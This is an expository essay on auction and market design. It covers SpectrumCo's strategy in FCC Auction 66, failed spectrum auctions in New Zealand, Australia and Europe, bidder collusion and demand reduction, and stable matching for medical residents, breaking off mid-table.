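The newcomer does best if both prices rise together and it can steer them. Let a and b be the prices at which it will quit if both rivals are still bidding. If A's rival drops out just then, B will still cost (b + 6)/2 on average, and if B's rival drops out, A will cost (a + 10)/2. The newcomer should quit where it would break even in both cases:

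a + (b + 6)/2 = 10 and b + (a + 10)/2 = 10,

which gives a = 6 and b = 2. From that point on, the pair would cost 8 + 4 on average, a loss of 2. Both rivals last that long with probability 4/10 × 4/6, or about 27 per cent, so quitting adds 0.53 to the profit.

| Order of price rises | When the newcomer quits | Chance of quitting | Average loss avoided | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Never | 0 | – | 2 |
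| B first | B reaches 5 | 17% | 0.5 | 2.08 |
| A first | A reaches 7 | 30% | 1.5 | 2.45 |
| Both, steered | A at 6 and B at 2 | 27% | 2 | 2.53 |

The same rule holds when each licence has some value of its own. The newcomer should keep bidding as long as it would expect a profit from winning either licence at its current price, after allowing for what the other will probably cost. It should quit when that expected profit falls to zero for both. If several rivals are still bidding for a licence, the newcomer should wait to quit until only one is left, because until then it runs no risk of winning.

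A's price is the more uncertain of the two, so the newcomer gains by raising it early. If the two prices had to rise in equal steps, the newcomer's best strategy would be to quit when both reached about 3.7, for an expected profit of 2.41.

A rival can use the order in which prices rise against the newcomer. Suppose the pair of licences is worth 2 to the newcomer, the rival for licence 1 will stop at 1, and the rival for licence 2 will stop somewhere between 0 and 3. If the price of licence 2 rises first, the newcomer bids up to 1 for it. But if the rival for licence 2 can push up the price of licence 1 first, the newcomer gives up before that price reaches 1, and the rival gets licence 2 for nothing.

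### Forecasting prices from budgets

A bidder who knew the final prices would have no exposure problem, but before Auction 66, analysts' forecasts of total revenue ranged from $7 billion to $15 billion. Companies were about as unsure what licences were worth to them. Bulow and colleagues knew of a successful bidder in an earlier auction that had valued a Chicago licence at $30 per person covered, plus or minus $60. They suspect this uncertainty is why companies often give their bidding teams a fixed budget and let them choose what to buy.

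Budgets make prices predictable. A bidder's exposure, as this forecast defines it, is the sum of all its bids in a round, including any high bids it already holds. This is what the bidder would have to pay if all those bids won. A company with $100 million might be happy with any of ten similar licences. At $5 million each, it bids on all ten and its exposure is $50 million. At $10 million each, its exposure reaches $100 million. At $20 million each, it can bid on only five, so its exposure is still $100 million. If all companies behave like this, total exposure rises to the sum of their budgets and stays there, while the total of the standing high bids takes many more rounds to reach that level.

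Ordinary supply and demand gives the same result. If the standing bids total $10 billion and exposure is $15 billion, companies want one and a half times as much spectrum as there is. How far prices must rise to remove the excess normally depends on how quickly demand falls. But if companies always spend their whole budget, their demand is inversely proportional to price, so prices should rise by half, bringing the total to $15 billion. In one calculation by Bulow and colleagues, such companies account for $10 billion of the exposure, and the final total lies between $13.5 billion and $16.5 billion under very different assumptions about everyone else. Without such companies, the same assumptions give a total between about $12 billion and $24 billion.

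The advisers checked the pattern in ten FCC auctions, including Auction 66. Exposure reached 90 per cent of the final revenue between the 4th and 21st rounds, in auctions that lasted from 49 to 161 rounds. At that point, the standing bids were less than half their final level in eight of the ten auctions, and 52 and 82 per cent of it in the other two.

These figures are calculated in hindsight. A bidder in the middle of an auction does not know the final total and has to judge whether exposure has stopped rising. In the larger auctions, exposure never went much more than 10 per cent above final revenue. It went further above in some of the smaller ones, but stayed well above for long in only one. In Auction 66, exposure peaked at $14.2 billion in round 11. From round 15 on, a bidder who used current exposure to forecast final revenue would always have been within 10 per cent, even though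 standing bids in round 15 were still 40 per cent below their final level.

The forecast failed in Auction 73, in early 2008. Exposure peaked at $25.6 billion, but the auction raised only $19.6 billion. Most of the gap came from Google, which had lobbied the FCC to make the winner of one large block of spectrum open its network to other companies' devices and software. The condition would apply only if bids for the block reached about $4.6 billion. Google bid $4.7 billion and stopped bidding once Verizon outbid it. Without Google's bid, peak exposure would have been about $20.9 billion, within 7 per cent of the result. Anyone using the forecast had to know that Google might bid only to trigger the condition, a possibility people had discussed before the auction.

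### The play

Bidding in Auction 66 began on the regional licences. They all started at about the same price per MHz-pop, and their prices rose together because nearly everyone bid the minimum. But the licences for the Northeast and the West, which included New York and Los Angeles, were certain to end up costing much more than those for the interior. If prices kept rising in step, bidding would end first in the interior. SpectrumCo might then win the Mississippi Valley licence before it knew whether it could afford the Northeast one.

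In round 9, on the morning of Monday 14 August, SpectrumCo made a series of jump bids, which are bids far above the minimum. The rules in the Federal Register let a company choose among nine amounts for each licence, starting at the minimum bid and rising in steps of a tenth of it. When the minimum was 20 per cent above the standing bid, the top amount was a little more than double the standing bid. SpectrumCo bid the top amount on every regional licence for the Northeast and the West, which raised their prices from about $0.20 to $0.40 per MHz-pop. It mainly wanted to find out quickly what the coasts would cost, and did not expect to win at those prices, though it would have been content to.

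Wireless DBS now had about two hours to decide whether to risk hundreds of millions of dollars more. It used a waiver to gain time. Its exposure was still $2.03 billion in round 12, but fell to $196 million in the next round and soon to zero. It left without a licence and complained to the FCC that the rules put new entrants at a disadvantage.

Other companies soon outbid SpectrumCo on the coasts. By Monday evening the high bids came to just over $5 billion on the regional licences, which had 40 MHz of spectrum, but only $737 million on the smaller licences, which had 50 MHz. If budgets limited the total to about $14 billion, far more than a proportionate share was going to the regional licences. On Tuesday morning SpectrumCo switched to the smaller licences, the only large bidder to do so that early. By midday Wednesday the regional licences stood at $7.6 billion, or $0.67 per MHz-pop, and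 were still rising. Under the forecast, that left at most $6.7 billion for the smaller licences, or $0.47 per MHz-pop.

The other companies could see the same figures. Bulow and colleagues suggest that the established phone companies put less effort into forecasting because they did not face an all-or-nothing decision. The activity rule also made it awkward to switch between large and small licences, so companies did not simply move to the cheapest spectrum.

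SpectrumCo still had to assemble a network from medium-sized areas. It wanted 20 of the 50 MHz, which the forecast priced at about $2.6 billion. At first it bid for 30 MHz in the big cities. Then it defended its B licences there, gradually let rivals take the C licences, and used the freed bidding rights to fill in smaller markets.

Late in the auction, a rival would sometimes outbid it on a minor licence such as Lexington, Kentucky. If budgets fixed total spending, giving up Lexington would leave the rival with less money to spend elsewhere, and SpectrumCo would save about 40 per cent of the bid on its other licences. But a sign of weakness might tempt someone to challenge it in New York, which could easily cost $50 million. SpectrumCo fought for almost everything. The auction ended in September after 161 rounds:

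| Buyer | Winning bids | Price per MHz-pop |
|---|---|---|
| SpectrumCo | $2.38 billion | $0.45 |
| Cingular | $1.33 billion | $0.55 |
| T-Mobile | $4.18 billion | $0.63 |
| Verizon | $2.81 billion | $0.73 |
| MetroPCS | $1.39 billion | $0.96 |
| The four phone companies together | $9.72 billion | $0.68 |

### Theorem, data and judgement

SpectrumCo could work out from the mathematics of the exposure problem which way to push prices, but not when to jump or by how much. The exact quitting point depends on how likely each rival is to stop at each price, and nobody knew that for hundreds of licences. The proofs also assume a single newcomer who controls the prices, and rivals who simply bid up to what a licence is worth to them.

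The budget forecast relied on a pattern in how firms finance themselves, which is that they fix their spending in advance. The advisers confirmed this pattern from public records of past bids. Standard auction theory instead derives prices from what items are worth to bidders. The forecast probably saved SpectrumCo the most money, because it prompted the move from regional licences, which ended at an average of $0.71 per MHz-pop, to B licences, which ended at $0.45.

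The timing of the jump bid relied on a judgement that a rival, Wireless DBS, could not easily commit more money without first explaining the situation to senior managers at two separate companies. Its satellite customers were also more rural than cable customers, so a sudden rise in coastal prices may have suited it badly.

It is uncertain whether the jump bid drove Wireless DBS out. Satellite Today's *DirecTV, Echostar Fall Back In U.S. Government Spectrum Auction* (2006) shows that Wireless DBS had fallen from 12 provisional wins after round 5 to four after round 8, before the jump. Techdirt's *Satellite TV Companies First Wireless Auction Casualties* offered a simpler explanation, that prices had risen past the roughly $1 billion the companies had talked of spending. But Wireless DBS still had more than $2 billion of bids open in round 12, so $1 billion was not its limit. The jump probably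 made it leave sooner. Nobody knows whether it would otherwise have stayed to the end, or followed SpectrumCo to the smaller licences and raised their prices.

### Was it really $1.1 billion?

The advisers' figure compares SpectrumCo with the auction's four other largest buyers, all of them established phone companies. At their average price, its licences would have cost $3.56 billion, or $1.19 billion more than it paid. But the companies did not buy identical things. MetroPCS, for example, bought mostly in dense cities, where spectrum costs more per person. The average prices that Bulow and colleagues report allow other comparisons:

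| Compared with | Price per MHz-pop | SpectrumCo's saving |
|---|---|---|
| Regional licences | $0.705 | $1.34 billion |
| The four phone companies | $0.68 | $1.19 billion |
| The same without MetroPCS | $0.64 | $1.02 billion |
| C licences | $0.548 | $0.51 billion |
| A licences | $0.417 | –$0.18 billion |

C licences covered the same areas as SpectrumCo's B licences but had half the spectrum. SpectrumCo's saving falls by more than half when measured against C licence prices, and it varies a good deal between markets. The FCC's list of final bids (2006) shows that in Norfolk, Virginia, SpectrumCo paid $28.6 million for 20 MHz while another company paid $7.0 million for 10 MHz, so SpectrumCo paid about twice as much per MHz.

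SpectrumCo saved nothing compared with the price of the A licences. But those licences covered 734 small areas, and assembling a national network from them would have been much riskier. In the five largest markets, which a national network needs, B licences were also 21 per cent cheaper than A licences. A fair estimate is that SpectrumCo saved between half a billion and a billion dollars or more compared with other practical ways of buying a national network.

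It is harder to say how much of the saving SpectrumCo owed to its advisers. Nobody knows what it would have done without them, and this was a single auction. Bulow and colleagues themselves say that luck surely contributed, and that strategy put SpectrumCo "in a position to be lucky". They also note that other large bidders could have raised its costs late in the auction but did not.

If the budget theory is right, SpectrumCo's saving came mainly at the expense of companies with fixed budgets, not the Treasury. Those companies would have spent the same amount whatever SpectrumCo paid, but they got less spectrum for their money.

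### The business of advising bidders

Like SpectrumCo, T-Mobile had an auction theorist advising it in Auction 66, the economist Peter Cramton. *Experience of Peter Cramton Advising Bidders in Spectrum Auctions* lists 46 jobs for bidders since 1994 and 20 for governments and others, never for both sides in the same auction. The work includes running mock auctions with the client's team, building simulators, tracking rivals' bids and sometimes influencing the rules. For T-Mobile, Cramton worked on a rule the FCC adopted about what bidders could learn during the auction.

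The list presents T-Mobile's paying less than Verizon as a success, but most bidders can find another that paid more, and T-Mobile itself paid 40 per cent more than SpectrumCo. When an Italian client paid slightly more than a rival in 2000, Cramton said the rival had bid badly and been lucky. Another client, Pocket Communications, paid much less than other bidders for its licences in 1996 and has since gone out of business. Advisers who judge their own work this way will tend to credit good results to skill, which is a reason for caution about the $1.1 billion figure too.

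### The FCC restricts jump bids

For Auction 73 the FCC allowed only one bid amount per round on most licences, which ruled out jump bids. It explained that companies had seldom used the higher amounts to show what a licence was worth to them, and more often to send signals. It kept three amounts for individual licences in the C Block, where small bidders might need to catch up with a bid on a package. It also hid bidders' names during the auction and stopped the minimum bid on any licence from rising by more than $100 million in a round, partly because companies might need time to approve more money. A bidder could still add up everyone's bids to forecast the total, but it was much harder to put pressure on a particular rival.

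Bulow and colleagues doubt that banning jump bids improves efficiency. In their model, the newcomer pays exactly what the licences are worth to the rivals it displaces. Its profit therefore equals the gain in total value, and limiting how it influences prices can only reduce that gain. But the proof covers only one newcomer, and Auction 66 had two. SpectrumCo had no reason to consider the harm its jump bid did to the other.

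The FCC also addressed the exposure problem by letting companies bid on the C Block licences for all 50 states as one package. In *License Complementarity and Package Bidding*, Xiao and Yuan (2019) used the bids from Auction 73 to estimate what would have happened if the FCC had allowed packages in another block as well. They found that, without packages, the largest part of the exposure problem came from big bidders quitting too early. Allowing both package and single bids would have reduced the problem, but it would also have given more licences to large companies and fewer to smaller ones.

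### What became of the licences

SpectrumCo never built its network. *Testimony of David L. Cohen* (Cohen, 2012) gives Comcast's account, presented to a Senate committee when the consortium wanted to sell its spectrum. SpectrumCo had won 137 licences before deciding what services to offer. Over the next few years it spent more than $20 million clearing old microwave links from the spectrum and tested three kinds of 4G equipment. Sprint left in 2007, and Cox left in 2009 with its share of the spectrum. The remaining partners concluded that a network would cost at least $10 billion to $11 billion, and that 20 MHz would be too little if the network attracted many customers.

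In 2012 SpectrumCo's cable company owners sold its 122 licences for $3.6 billion to Verizon, a potential competitor, according to *Verizon Wireless completes spectrum purchase*. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Changes to Verizon-Cable Company Transactions to Protect Consumers* described the spectrum as unused. The department allowed the sale, partly because it would bring the spectrum into use and much of it would pass to T-Mobile, but cut back agreements under which Verizon and the cable companies would have sold each other's services.

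The licences had therefore gone to a buyer that left them idle for about six years, a poor result for an auction meant to promote intensive use of the spectrum. The consortium still earned at least 7 per cent a year before expenses, since the licences it sold had cost it less than $2.4 billion. Much of that profit came from buying cheaply in 2006. At the phone companies' average price, the original set would have cost almost as much as Verizon paid for the licences that remained.

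## Spectrum auctions that failed although the theory was known

Other governments' spectrum sales between 1989 and 2001 come close to a test of how much good auction rules contribute. The American auctions alone are not enough, because nobody sold the same licences under worse rules. The other governments used formats that economists had studied for years, and some sold licences for almost nothing.

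### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand began selling spectrum in 1989 through sealed tenders under Vickrey's second-price rule, with no reserve price. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) reports that one winner bid NZ$7 million and paid the runner-up's bid of NZ$5,000. This is almost certainly the nationwide cellular licence listed at $5,000 in the official results, Radio Spectrum Management's *Radio Frequency Tender 2*. Telecom got that licence, while BellSouth paid $25.2 million for the adjacent band of the same width. After a court case, the government re-tendered the $5,000 licence in 1993. *On the Use of Vickrey Auctions for Spectrum Allocation in Developing Countries* (Anandalingam, 2001) reports another sale in which a firm bid $100,000 and paid $6. Alexandrova and Northcott describe a university student who bid $5 for a small-town television licence and paid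 nothing because nobody else had bid.

This is consistent with Vickrey's theorem, which is about how to bid. The seller's revenue depends on the second-highest bid, which can be tiny even when many people bid. The New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering* (1990) lists 16 bids for one lot. The highest was $307,700, the next was $45,000, and nine of the 16 were $121 or less.

A reserve price protects the seller when competition is this thin. Suppose there is only one bidder, who is equally likely to value the item at any amount from $0 to $120. Without a reserve, a second-price auction earns nothing. A reserve of $60 sells the item half the time and so earns $30 on average. Myerson had worked out in 1981 how to set such prices.

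The gap between the two highest bids caused most of the outrage, but it is a poor measure of what New Zealand lost. The textbook chapter *Vickrey Auction* describes a "political nightmare" over a nationwide licence that drew a bid of $110 million and sold for the second bid of $11 million. Under first-price rules, a company that expected weak competition would never have bid $110 million. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that New Zealand's cellular prices were very similar to American ones after adjusting for population. The second-price rule may therefore have cost the country little on its most valuable licences, apart from the $5,000 one, but it let voters see how much more the winners had been willing to pay. New Zealand went back to first-price tenders in 1991 and held its first simultaneous ascending auction in 1996.

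Australia used first-price sealed bids in 1993 to sell two licences for satellite television. It required no deposits and set no penalty for default. Two bidders each submitted many bids for the same licences and later defaulted on the ones they didn't like. Suppose a company bids $100 million, $90 million and $80 million for one licence, and its best rival bids $75 million. The company can default twice and take the licence for $80 million. A bid that can be abandoned without penalty is a free option to buy, so a high bid does not show that the bidder values the licence highly. The final prices were about $100 million below the original bids, by Anandalingam's account, and the resales delayed pay television by nearly a year.

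McMillan, the FCC's adviser, reported the New Zealand and Australian cases in *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994), and the FCC's rules included deposits and withdrawal penalties. But governments kept making new mistakes in their auction rules. In 2000, Turkey sold two phone licences one after the other and made the price of the first the reserve price for the second. One company bid far more for the first licence than it could have been worth with a competitor in the market. Nobody would pay that much for the second licence, so it went unsold and the company avoided a competitor.

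### Nine European auctions

In 2000 and 2001, nine western European governments auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile services. The licences were so alike that most analysts expected roughly the same price per head everywhere. Klemperer (2001), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, describes what happened:

| Country | Date | Licences | Bidders | Bidders per licence | Euros per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
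| Britain | March–April 2000 | 5 | 13 | 2.6 | 650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 170 |
| Germany | July–August 2000 | 6 | 7 | 1.2 | 615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 100 |
| Switzerland | November–December 2000 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Belgium | March 2001 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Denmark | September 2001 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 95 |

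(Germany and Austria each sold 12 blocks of spectrum, and six companies ended up with two blocks each. The table counts these as six licences.)

Part of the decline is due to timing. European telecom shares fell by more than a third between the British and Swiss auctions, and by 2001 analysts valued the licences at about a tenth of what they had predicted a year earlier. But the Dutch auction took place between the British and German ones and raised barely a quarter as much per head as either. A week before the Swiss auction was due to start, analysts still expected it to raise 400 to 600 euros per head. Klemperer thinks all six auctions of 2000 should have raised more than 300 euros per head.

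Britain had four mobile phone companies and at first planned to sell four licences. Its advisers feared that nobody else would bid in an ascending auction, because the existing companies had customers and masts and could always outbid a newcomer. They therefore designed an "Anglo-Dutch" auction, in which the price would rise until five bidders were left, and those five would then make sealed bids for the four licences. When it became possible to offer a fifth licence, they went back to an ascending auction. No company could win more than one licence, so at least one had to go to a newcomer, and nobody knew which newcomer would win it. Britain also chose to sell before any other country and spent a long time marketing the licences. Nine newcomers entered, and the auction raised 39 billion euros.

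The Netherlands copied the British auction, but it had five existing companies and five licences. The strongest potential newcomers, including Deutsche Telekom and Hutchison, partnered with existing companies. Only Versatel, a weak newcomer, bid against them. During the auction a rival, Telfort, sent Versatel a letter threatening to sue for damages if it kept bidding, and Versatel stopped. The government did nothing. Excluding Telfort would have ended the auction immediately, because there was only one more bidder than licences, and a fine would have had to be hundreds of millions of euros or more to deter anyone. The government had forecast revenue of almost 10 billion euros and raised less than 3 billion.

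Italy tried to guard against this by reserving the right to withdraw a licence if serious bidders did not outnumber licences. Six companies bid for five licences, and one quit after less than two days, when bidding was just above the reserve price.

In Switzerland nine companies planned to bid for four licences. The government allowed them to form partnerships until the last minute, and in the week before the auction the nine became four. It postponed the sale for a month and tried to change the rules, but the remaining bidders insisted that the original rules were legally binding. Britain had kept the right to cancel its auction in such a case. Five days before the planned start, a Swiss official had predicted that the licences would sell for twenty times the reserve price. The four bidders paid almost exactly the reserve, which was a thirtieth of the British price per head and a fiftieth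 of what the Swiss had once hoped for.

Denmark faced the Dutch problem a year later, with four existing companies and four licences. It used sealed bids, charged every winner the fourth-highest bid, and kept the number of bidders secret so that the existing companies could not be sure they had no competition from newcomers. One newcomer entered and displaced an existing company. The auction raised 95 euros per head, almost double what most analysts had expected.

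### Why weaker bidders stay away

Preparing a serious bid is expensive, and in an ascending auction the strongest bidder can always top a rival's offer. A company that expects to be outbid therefore saves money by not entering. The strongest bidder may then win at a very low price.

The same thing happens in takeovers. In 1995 the drug company Glaxo offered £9 billion for Wellcome. Zeneca was willing to pay about £10 billion and Roche considered offering £11 billion, but Wellcome was worth a little more to Glaxo than to either of them, and a bid would have cost tens of millions of pounds to prepare. Neither bid, and Glaxo got Wellcome for £9 billion.

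In a sealed first-price auction, a strong bidder has to guess the lowest bid that will win. If it guesses too low, a weaker rival wins. This gives weaker companies a reason to enter, but it also means the licence sometimes goes to a company that values it less.

Sealed bids do not help if taking part costs too much. In 1991 Britain sold regional television franchises by sealed bid and required a detailed programming plan for each region. In most regions the winners paid between £9 and £16 per head of population. In the Midlands, the existing broadcaster realised that nobody else had prepared a plan, and won with a bid of a twentieth of a penny per head.

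A bidder can also use theory to discourage rivals from bidding. Before the 1995 sale of the Los Angeles mobile licence, Pacific Telephone, which ran California's local phone network, hired a prominent auction theorist to give seminars to the rest of the industry. The theorist warned that the winner's curse made it risky to outbid the local company. Pacific Telephone repeated the point in full-page newspaper advertisements in its main competitors' home cities. The licence sold for $26 per head, while the one for Chicago, which the industry considered less valuable, sold for $31. The seminars may not have caused the difference, since Pacific Telephone had advantages in California and its Chicago counterpart could not bid. But the theorist's argument was correct, and Pacific Telephone gained if its rivals believed it.

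### How bidders used the rules to collude

Companies in an ordinary market find it hard to keep up a secret agreement on prices because they have to agree on how to divide the market, notice when somebody cheats, punish the cheat and keep outsiders away. An ascending auction of several licences makes all of this easier. The market is already divided into licences, everyone sees each bid immediately, and a company can punish a rival by bidding up a licence the rival wants.

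In an American auction in 1996–97, U.S. West and a smaller company, McLeod, both wanted licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but U.S. West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences on which McLeod was the high bidder. U.S. West had shown no interest in them before, and the last three digits of its bids referred to the Rochester licence. McLeod understood the message and gave up Rochester. McLeod later regained the lead on the Iowa licences with higher bids, so U.S. West paid nothing for the bids it had used as punishment.

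Germany's 1999 auction of ten blocks of spectrum had only two serious bidders, Mannesmann and T-Mobil. A new bid had to be at least 10 per cent above the old one. In the first round, Mannesmann bid 18.18 million marks per megahertz for blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million for blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10 per cent to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20. T-Mobil took this as an offer to split the blocks evenly at 20 million per megahertz, as one of its managers later told a newspaper. In the second round it bid 20 million for blocks 1 to 5 and did not bid on the others, and the auction ended.

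Sellers can fix the size of bids and hide bidders' names, as the FCC later did. They can also offer fewer, larger lots, which are harder for bidders to divide among themselves. Klemperer also wants competition authorities to do more. A week before the Austrian 3G auction, Telekom Austria said publicly that it would be satisfied with two of the 12 blocks, but would try for a third if one of its rivals did. Klemperer thinks no authority would let a dominant company in an ordinary market announce that it would settle for a sixth of the sales if its five competitors did the same.

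### Demand reduction

Bidders can also keep prices down without sending each other messages. Suppose a government sells two identical licences in an ascending auction. A large company values each at $100 million. A small company wants only one and will pay up to $60 million.

If the large company bids for both licences, both prices rise to $60 million before the small one gives up. The large company pays $120 million for licences worth $200 million to it, a profit of $80 million. It could instead bid for only one licence from the start. There would then be two bidders for two licences, and the auction would end at the reserve price:

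| Reserve price per licence | Large company's profit if it bids for two | Its profit if it bids for one | Its better choice | Government's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $80 million | $90 million | One | $20 million |
| $30 million | $80 million | $70 million | Two | $120 million |

Economists call this demand reduction. With the low reserve, it costs the government $100 million. It also wastes $40 million of value, because a licence worth $100 million to the large company goes to a company that values it at $60 million. The assumptions of Milgrom's theorem about the simultaneous ascending auction rule out such behaviour. Raising the reserve by $20 million makes the large company compete, and revenue rises sixfold.

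Seven companies bid in Germany's 3G auction, and one dropped out. The two largest, Deutsche Telekom and Mannesmann (by then part of Vodafone), could then settle for two blocks each or push up the price until another rival left. Vodafone-Mannesmann ended some of its bids with the digit 6, apparently to suggest stopping with six winners. Deutsche Telekom kept pushing up the price for a long time, then settled for two blocks without driving out another rival. The government got both a high price and six competing companies. Klemperer considers Deutsche Telekom's behaviour a mistake, though other economists have argued that it may have been rational.

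Austria copied the German rules three months later, with a reserve price per head only an eighth of what the German auction had raised. Six companies bid for the 12 blocks. To win a third block, a company would have had to push the price up a long way to drive out a rival, and then pay that price for all three. The bidding ended after a few rounds, and each company won two blocks. People in the industry suspected that the companies kept bidding even that long only to make the competition look real.

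### Does advanced theory matter?

Klemperer concludes from these cases that an auction needs enough bidders, protection against collusion, a serious reserve price and rules the seller can credibly enforce. He regards all this as elementary economics, and most of the advanced literature as secondary for practical design.

Klemperer's main example in *Using and Abusing Economic Theory* (Klemperer 2002) is Milgrom and Weber's result that ascending auctions earn more when bidders' information is correlated. Suppose bidders value a licence at 700 euros per head and an ascending auction raises 650, leaving them a profit of 50. Calculations by John Riley and Huagang Li suggest that, for moderate correlations, sealed bids would increase bidders' profits by about 10 to 20 per cent, so the seller would get 640 or 645 euros. An effect of this size cannot explain revenues that ranged from 20 to 650 euros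 per head. Klemperer believes that the theorem nevertheless helped persuade the Dutch planners to choose an ascending auction, when they should have been worrying about attracting bidders.

Klemperer was the main auction theorist advising the British government, so he has an interest in a comparison that favours Britain. But he and another economist, Emiel Maasland, predicted the Dutch failure, and the Dutch press quoted the prediction. That is much better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. His claim that Anglo-Dutch auctions would have rescued the Dutch and Italian sales is less well supported. The format did very well in laboratory tests, but Britain never used it for the real sale, and the Danish success is a single case.

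Those who credit formal design can reply that the problems Klemperer calls elementary are also part of the theory. An appendix to Vickrey's 1961 paper shows that a weaker bidder can win a first-price sealed-bid auction. The incentive to reduce demand emerges when each bidder's best strategy is calculated in the ordinary way. The British team spent more than two years developing theories and testing designs in experiments, rather than relying on common sense alone. Klemperer himself writes in *Auctions* (2004) that good auction theory has made the difference between successful auctions and disastrous ones. On this view, the Dutch planners used too little theory, because they relied on a theorem's conclusion but ignored its assumption that the number of bidders is fixed.

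The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both think the Dutch government should have asked who would bid. Theory can explain why that matters, but somebody still has to find out who the bidders will be.

Economists also disagree about what counts as failure. In *Spectrum Auctions* (2023), Myers, who has long experience at Britain's communications regulator, ranks getting spectrum to the right companies above raising revenue, and recommends reserve prices below market value so that licences don't go unsold. Klemperer accepts that most governments put efficiency first, and that there is no clear evidence that the low-priced auctions allocated licences any worse than the others. The Dutch and Swiss auctions failed to raise much money, but they may have given the licences to the right companies.

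### The same theorem in different markets

In theory, an ascending auction tends to give licences to the companies that value them most. This suited Britain, where nobody knew who would win the fifth licence and many companies thought they had a chance. In the Netherlands, outsiders could tell from the same tendency that they would probably lose. The difference came from the number of existing phone companies, which anyone could have looked up.

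Other facts were harder to find. After the British auction, companies knew which of their rivals were strong, and no later 3G auction in Europe attracted more than seven bidders. A government that copied the British rules in October 2000 therefore faced a different group of bidders, even if its licences were identical. Designers also had to know whether the law allowed rivals to form partnerships and whether the government would enforce its own rules against a company it needed.

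The best format for attracting bidders can also depend on who the bidders are. When Britain paid companies to cut greenhouse gas emissions in 2002, Klemperer, Cramton and Maskin recommended an open auction, because small firms would have found it too expensive to work out a sensible sealed bid.

Later advisers have chosen auction formats to suit the market. For a Dutch sale of 5G spectrum, DotEcon (2020) recommended selling three large blocks by sealed bid, at most one to each company, with every winner paying the lowest winning bid. It recommended a clock auction for the rest. A consultation paper from the Austrian regulator, RTR (2022), suggested a simple clock auction for one possible sale, unless licences in different regions were worth much more together or companies seemed likely to bid to drive up prices.

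## Matching doctors to hospitals and kidney donors to patients

In an auction, prices determine who gets what. Hospitals care which junior doctors they hire, so a doctor cannot win a job just by offering to work for less. *Marketplaces, Markets, and Market Design* (Roth, 2018) describes a matching market as one in which each side chooses and must also be chosen. Economists have helped redesign two such markets, one for doctors' first jobs and one for donated kidneys, which almost no country lets people buy.

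American medical graduates start as residents, who treat patients under supervision for three to seven years. From about 1900, hospitals competed for them by making offers earlier and earlier. By the 1940s students were signing contracts two years before they graduated, when they knew little about clinical work and hospitals knew little about their abilities. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to hold back transcripts and references until a fixed date. Offers then came later, but hospitals demanded quick answers. Students on the waiting list for a better job wanted to delay answering, so waiting lists hardly moved, and people made last-minute decisions that they regretted and sometimes went back on.

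In the early 1950s the profession set up a clearinghouse, now called the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), or the Match. Students and hospitals still interview each other, then each submits a ranking of the other side, and an algorithm assigns the jobs. By Roth's count, it filled over 95 per cent of positions into the 1970s.

### Stable matchings and deferred acceptance

A matching is stable if no participant, and no pair of participants, would rather leave it. A doctor and a hospital would leave it to match with each other if the doctor prefers that hospital to her assigned one and the hospital either has a free place or prefers her to one of its assigned doctors.

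Suppose three hospitals have one place each, and three doctors want them:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | City | Mercy | Lakeside |
| Eric | Mercy | City | Lakeside |
| Faye | City | Mercy | Lakeside |
| City Hospital | Eric | Dora | Faye |
| Mercy Hospital | Dora | Eric | Faye |
| Lakeside Hospital | Dora | Eric | Faye |

Sending Faye to City, Dora to Mercy and Eric to Lakeside would be unstable, because Eric and City would both rather have each other.

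The deferred acceptance algorithm always finds a stable matching here. Each doctor applies to her first choice. Each hospital provisionally holds the best applications it has places for and rejects the rest. Rejected doctors apply to their next choice, and a hospital drops an application it is holding if a better one arrives. Nothing is final until the applications stop:

1. Dora and Faye apply to City, and Eric applies to Mercy. City holds Dora's application and rejects Faye's.
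2. Faye applies to Mercy, which prefers Eric and rejects her.
3. Faye applies to Lakeside, which has no other applicant.

Dora gets City, Eric gets Mercy and Faye gets Lakeside. Faye would rather be at City, but City has already rejected her for someone it prefers, and it only replaces a doctor with one it likes better. The same reasoning applies to every doctor and hospital, so the result is stable.

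Hospitals can also make the offers. City then makes its first offer to Eric, while Mercy and Lakeside both make theirs to Dora. She holds Mercy's offer, so Lakeside moves down its list to Faye. Eric gets City and Dora gets Mercy. This matching is also stable, but it gives City and Mercy their first choices and Dora and Eric their second.

### Four theorems about the simple model

In the simple model, each doctor wants one job and ranks jobs without regard to where anyone else works. A hospital may have several places, but it judges each doctor separately. Roth states four theorems:

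1. A stable matching always exists.
2. When doctors apply, each gets the best job she could have in any stable matching. When hospitals make the offers, each hospital gets the best doctors it could have in any stable matching. The best stable matching for one side is the worst for the other.
3. The same doctors get jobs, and the same places are filled, in every stable matching. A hospital that fails to fill its places in one stable matching gets the same doctors in all of them.
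4. When doctors apply, an honest ranking is a dominant strategy for every doctor. When hospitals make the offers, it isn't, but the only doctors who can gain by lying are those who would get a different job if doctors applied instead. No algorithm that always produces a stable matching makes honesty a dominant strategy for everybody.

In the example, Dora can gain by listing only City when hospitals make the offers. She rejects Mercy, which then makes an offer to Eric. Eric prefers Mercy and rejects City, so City offers its place to Dora. But if City had preferred Faye to Dora, listing only City would have left Dora without a job. She would need to know the other rankings to be sure of gaining.

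David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the algorithm and the first theorem in 1962. Roth later showed that the medical clearinghouse had been running an equivalent algorithm, with hospitals making the offers, since 1951. Medical administrators had found it by trial and error, after trying and dropping another algorithm that gave students bad incentives. The theory later explained why the 1951 algorithm worked and which side it favoured.

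### Evidence that stability matters

If a matching is unstable, it is easy for people to find out. A doctor who gets her third choice needs only two phone calls to learn whether either of the hospitals she prefers would take her. In the 1960s, several British regions set up clearinghouses to stop early hiring, and they chose different algorithms:

| Region | Stable? | Survived? |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (from 1969) | Yes | Yes |
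| Cardiff | Yes | Yes |
| Edinburgh (1967) | No | No |
| Birmingham | No | No |
| Newcastle | No | No |
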